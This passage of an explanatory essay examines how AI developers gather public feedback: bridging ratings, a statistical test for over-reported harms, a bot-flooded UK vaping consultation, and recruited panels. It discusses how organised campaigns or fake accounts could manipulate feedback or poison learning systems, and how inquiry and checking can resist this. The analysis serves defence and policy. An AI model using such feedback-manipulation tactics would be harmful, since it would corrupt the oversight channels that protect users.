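Bridging can silence people who have been harmed if everyone else rejects their complaint. In the earlier example, note A might have been the more accurate correction, but X would still have kept it hidden if the smaller group disliked it because it helped tenants win disputes. More support from tenants would not have changed that.

There is some evidence that this happens to accurate notes. Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X never showed users the notes on 74% of these posts. Many of those notes may have had too few ratings, so the figure doesn't show how many failed because of opposition. The research organisation ISD warned of a "paradox of consensus" in a comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. Community Notes may keep people's trust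 partly by staying out of the most controversial disputes, which are often the ones where a correction matters most.

A single scale for viewpoints can represent left and right, but Truong and colleagues point out that people's biases can also follow race, gender, age or class. For example, a chatbot might give worse advice to people with foreign-sounding names, who may be spread across the political scale. Their agreement would then count as bridging, but they might still be too few to outweigh users who had never had the problem. More scales could help the algorithm recognise such groups, but Selvam and colleagues warn that it might learn differences in taste, such as whether people like humour, instead of differences that matter.

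Supporters of bridging can reply that a majority vote would often treat a minority worse. In a simple vote, the 15 people who supported note A would have won even if the note had unfairly attacked the other five. Bridging gives the smaller group some power to block such a note. People who disagree about politics can also agree about facts. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, although the subject was divisive.

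This is a good reply when a group wants to impose something on everyone else. It is much weaker when the system is already doing harm, because then the minority needs a change and the other side can block it. When raters on X don't agree on a note, the post appears without a correction, and a chatbot would likewise keep giving the wrong answer about deposits if its raters didn't agree.

A developer could avoid much of this harm by using bridging only to decide which changes to make automatically. Since the developer can't tell attackers from victims by ratings alone, it would send a complaint with strong support from one side to someone who could check it, instead of rejecting it.

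## Trials of checked reports and recruited panels

If a developer can't tell attackers from victims by counting ratings, it can instead investigate complaints and change the system only if it finds a fault. Or it can choose whom to ask for feedback. In both designs, a group can send as much feedback as it likes, but the amount doesn't directly change the model.

### Complaints that start an inquiry

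*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first design. People affected by an AI system report specific bad experiences with it. An administrator pools the reports over time, looks for patterns, and acts when the patterns meet a condition, such as one group reporting harm unusually often.

The administrator decides who may report. It could accept reports only from a chatbot's users, or also from their families and from people who never use the product, such as a patient whose doctor has an AI system write up appointments or a tenant whose landlord used a chatbot to draft a letter.

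The model for this is VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. A single report proves little, so health agencies watch for side effects that people report unusually often. The US consumer finance regulator instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. A company can evidently answer every complaint and still overlook the fault behind them.

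Some groups report harm more readily than others, so reports give a distorted picture of who was harmed. An administrator can accept the distortion, assume it stays within some limit, or measure it by verifying a sample of reports. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so most of the evidence comes from older reporting systems and tests on past data.

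### A test for over-represented groups

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a statistical test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

Suppose tenants in a small country are 1% of a chatbot's users, and the administrator wants to know whether they send more than twice their share of the reports, which would be 2%. One version of the test works like a gambler betting that they do. The gambler starts with \$1, and each new report changes the gambler's wealth $W$:

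$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}}\times\bigl(1+\lambda(x-0.02)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. When $\lambda = 1$, a report from the tenants multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.98 and any other report multiplies it by 0.98. If the tenants send no more than 2% of the reports, the chance of ever reaching \$1,000 is at most one in 1,000. An administrator could therefore test 100 groups at once and flag any that reached \$1,000, with at most a 10% chance of ever flagging a group wrongly.

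If the tenants send a tenth of all reports, 14 reports from them among 138 in total are enough for the test at its boldest setting. In practice, the test starts with small bets and adjusts them, so it takes longer. A group a tenth of the size that also sends ten times its share of reports would need 14 reports too, but among about 1,400. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the same harm takes longer to detect in smaller groups.

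The researchers first tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran through the reports in the order they arrived. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. A faster version with a looser guarantee flagged the young men after 34 reports, on February 22. The researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis, but an administrator watching hundreds of side effects at once would need stronger evidence for each.

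The second dataset covered about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders refused a mortgage in 2019. An applicant counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them, making applicants with healthy finances the most likely to report in some simulations and the least likely in others. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages for the betting version over 100 runs.

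| Over-representation needed | Who reported most | Reports before the first alarm | Actual rate of harm in the flagged group (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 times | Worst finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 times | Healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 times | Worst finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when the wrong people complained most, this version flagged groups that lenders had in fact treated worse. The faster version was less reliable. In one setting it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups suffered the harm only 5% more often than average.

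An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports. To conclude that the group also suffers more harm, the administrator has to assume something about how people report. If no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports for each real case of harm, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports must suffer harm at no less than 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. A campaign can break that assumption. If the tenants' union has persuaded its members to report five times as readily as other people, ten times their share of reports implies only twice the average harm. If they report ten times as readily, or invent enough cases to have the same effect, the same share is no evidence of extra harm. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone which of these is true.

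### What checking changes

An alarm takes only fourteen reports, which one person with a few fake accounts could send in an afternoon. An administrator who changed the system at every alarm would therefore be easy to manipulate. A false alarm does much less damage if it only starts an inquiry.

Suppose 14 tenants report that the chatbot gave them another country's deposit law, while a landlords' association files 500 reports that the chatbot is wrong to tell tenants elsewhere that they can dispute a deduction. Staff read the conversations in the company's logs and look up both laws. They find that the tenants are right and the association is wrong, so the developer corrects only the answer the tenants reported. Another 5,000 reports from the association wouldn't change that decision. Waze compares reported crashes with the speed of passing phones on the same principle, that a false report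 carries little weight when it contradicts a record the reporter doesn't control.

Discrimination is harder to check, because a single refusal may have an innocent explanation. Staff need records of how the system treated everyone, including people who never complained. Dai and colleagues had such records for the mortgages, so they could tell that some alarms concerned groups only 5% worse off than average. Staff investigating with the same data could have closed those cases. They could also expose a campaign by a group that lenders treated no worse than others.

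A campaign can still waste the staff's time. If the 14 genuine reports are mixed with 5,000 false ones, a random sample of 50 will miss all the genuine ones about 87% of the time. Staff can avoid this by sorting reports by allegation and checking a few of each kind. An opponent might then file absurd reports under the tenants' allegation to make it look like a hoax. But one confirmed wrong answer about the law is enough to justify a correction, however many false reports are filed with it.

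Strict checks can also exclude real victims. The tenant whose landlord used the chatbot has a letter but no transcript. Other harms build up over weeks, as in Dai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that keeps telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". A developer who accepted only complaints with a matching conversation would reject the tenant's complaint and might misunderstand the one about the partner.

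Who runs the inquiry also matters. A developer has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore what it finds or keep quiet about it. A charity or regulator can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but may see little beyond the reports. Customers such as hospitals fall between the two. They can collect complaints about an AI product from their own staff and press the supplier to act. Dai and colleagues regard attempts to game the reports as a serious concern, citing review bombing, in which crowds post hostile reviews. They think only a working system will show how serious the problem is.

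### Ninety thousand automated responses

In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on its plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. In 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore reported in *Tobacco Control* that the health department had classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026).

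Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that nearly all the suspect responses in the study answered the same three questions and opposed the restrictions, and that none included written comments. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without the suspect responses, 79.6% supported them. The department left the suspect responses out of its analysis, and the ban went ahead. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* gives the total as nearly 28,000 responses.

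The department classified these responses by how they had arrived. Their data didn't fit the route that the online form takes a person through, and many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the classification because the department refused to release the technical data. They think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign but couldn't identify who was behind it. The study also doesn't establish that the sender used AI, and a simple script could have ticked three boxes 90,000 times. The claim that AI was used comes from press coverage, including The Guardian's and Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026).

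The sender was careless, and a more careful campaign might have gone undetected. Language models can now write a different, plausible comment for every fake respondent, and a patient sender could spread the responses over many addresses and weeks. Departments also need some data about senders to detect such campaigns. A similar Irish consultation drew 15,821 responses that winter. Officials had collected no identifying information, so they couldn't identify any response as fraudulent and accepted people's word that they lived in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024).

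Removing automated responses doesn't settle how to treat responses from people who organise. In an earlier UK consultation, on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Many of those may have come from real people who held the view they signed. A government can deal with this by weighing arguments and evidence instead of counting responses, as the staff in the deposit example do, but this helps less when people simply want different things.

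### Choosing whom to ask

For disputes about preferences, a developer can recruit a panel. If it invites 1,000 people, the other 90,000 responses have nowhere to go.

In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly match the population, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, favoured those with support in both of the opinion groups they found (a form of bridging), and wrote the results up as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

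They then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. Both models were experimental, but in 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, a released model.

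OpenAI's version was more international and left less to the participants. *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, to review between five and 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choice. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

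Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers could pick up things the model missed, such as participants' wish for the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't practical. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI changed the document but reported no test of whether its models behaved differently afterwards. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-ranking rules, so the panel had least influence over the rules users can't override.

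*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published more of what these participants had asked for. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, a given person preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about 75% of its comparisons.

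The scoring rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 gets 8 × 2 = 16 points, and one that a single person writes and rates at 10 gets 10 points. This gives unusual concerns a lot of weight, which is safe only because OpenAI chose the participants. On an open website, anyone could write a criterion and rate it at 10. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the panel's dominant views.

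Panels are poor at finding rare harms. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a random panel of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody it has affected. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is 90%. Even a participant who knows about the fault needs a prompt that brings it out. If only one of 986 prompts does so, and each person gets at most 20 at random, that participant has about a 2% chance of getting it.

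That assumes the developer had thought to write the prompt. OpenAI chose its prompts in advance and recognised that this shaped the answers. Anthropic's participants could raise their own subjects, though its researchers decided which statements to remove. An organised group can't flood either panel, but 14 tenants with a problem can't bring it to one either. A developer could use complaints to help set the questions and have the panel answer those that records can't settle, such as how warm a chatbot should be. Neither trial tested this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

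### Closing the channel

A developer worried enough about capture could ignore users and have AI judges rate its models' answers. The September 2026 experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest what the developer would lose by doing so. The benefit of objections in real conversations partly reflects how the researchers measured success. They counted a problem as solved if the new answer addressed the objection, which is easier for a model that has read the objection.

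Their experiment with planted errors avoids most of this difficulty. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions and used a model to spoil each in four ways. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. The model also wrote objections like those a user might make. When given an objection, the large model fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without one. A small model fixed 77.9% with an objection and 42.7% without.

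A stronger model then acted as judge, seeing only the question and the two revised answers. In the 205 cases where the large model had fixed the error only with the objection's help, the judge preferred the correct answer 54.6% of the time, and the rest were ties or mistakes. In the small model's 574 cases, it preferred the correct answer 80.9% of the time, presumably because those errors were easier to see.

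AI judges are more likely to miss the mistakes that AI models can't fix unaided. When the large model judged the small model's answers, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed the objection. A developer who closed the channel could therefore still catch ordinary mistakes reasonably well, but would lose much of its ability to notice the ones its models don't understand.

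Newer judges may miss fewer errors, and a judge that could look up the law might catch the wrong deposit answer without any tenant's help. Nearly all the objections in these experiments were also correct, because the researchers had planted the errors, so the experiments didn't test what happens when an organised group objects to a good answer. Someone would still have to check the objections, but a developer can only check those it receives.

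### What EU law asks of systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and address any such loops with suitable safeguards. A lender's system that learned only from the loans it had approved would be an obvious concern, because it would have no data on which of the people it refused would have repaid.

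The article also requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It's unclear how far this covers an organised group of ordinary customers, who are authorised to press the feedback button and may mean what they say. The article doesn't limit how much influence one group may have, or require providers to collect feedback at all. Other parts of the Act deal with complaints, and Dai and colleagues cite Articles 85 and 87 as support for individual reporting. Article 85 lets people complain to a public authority if they believe someone has broken the Act.

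An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a tenant's question about a deposit would usually fall outside both groups.
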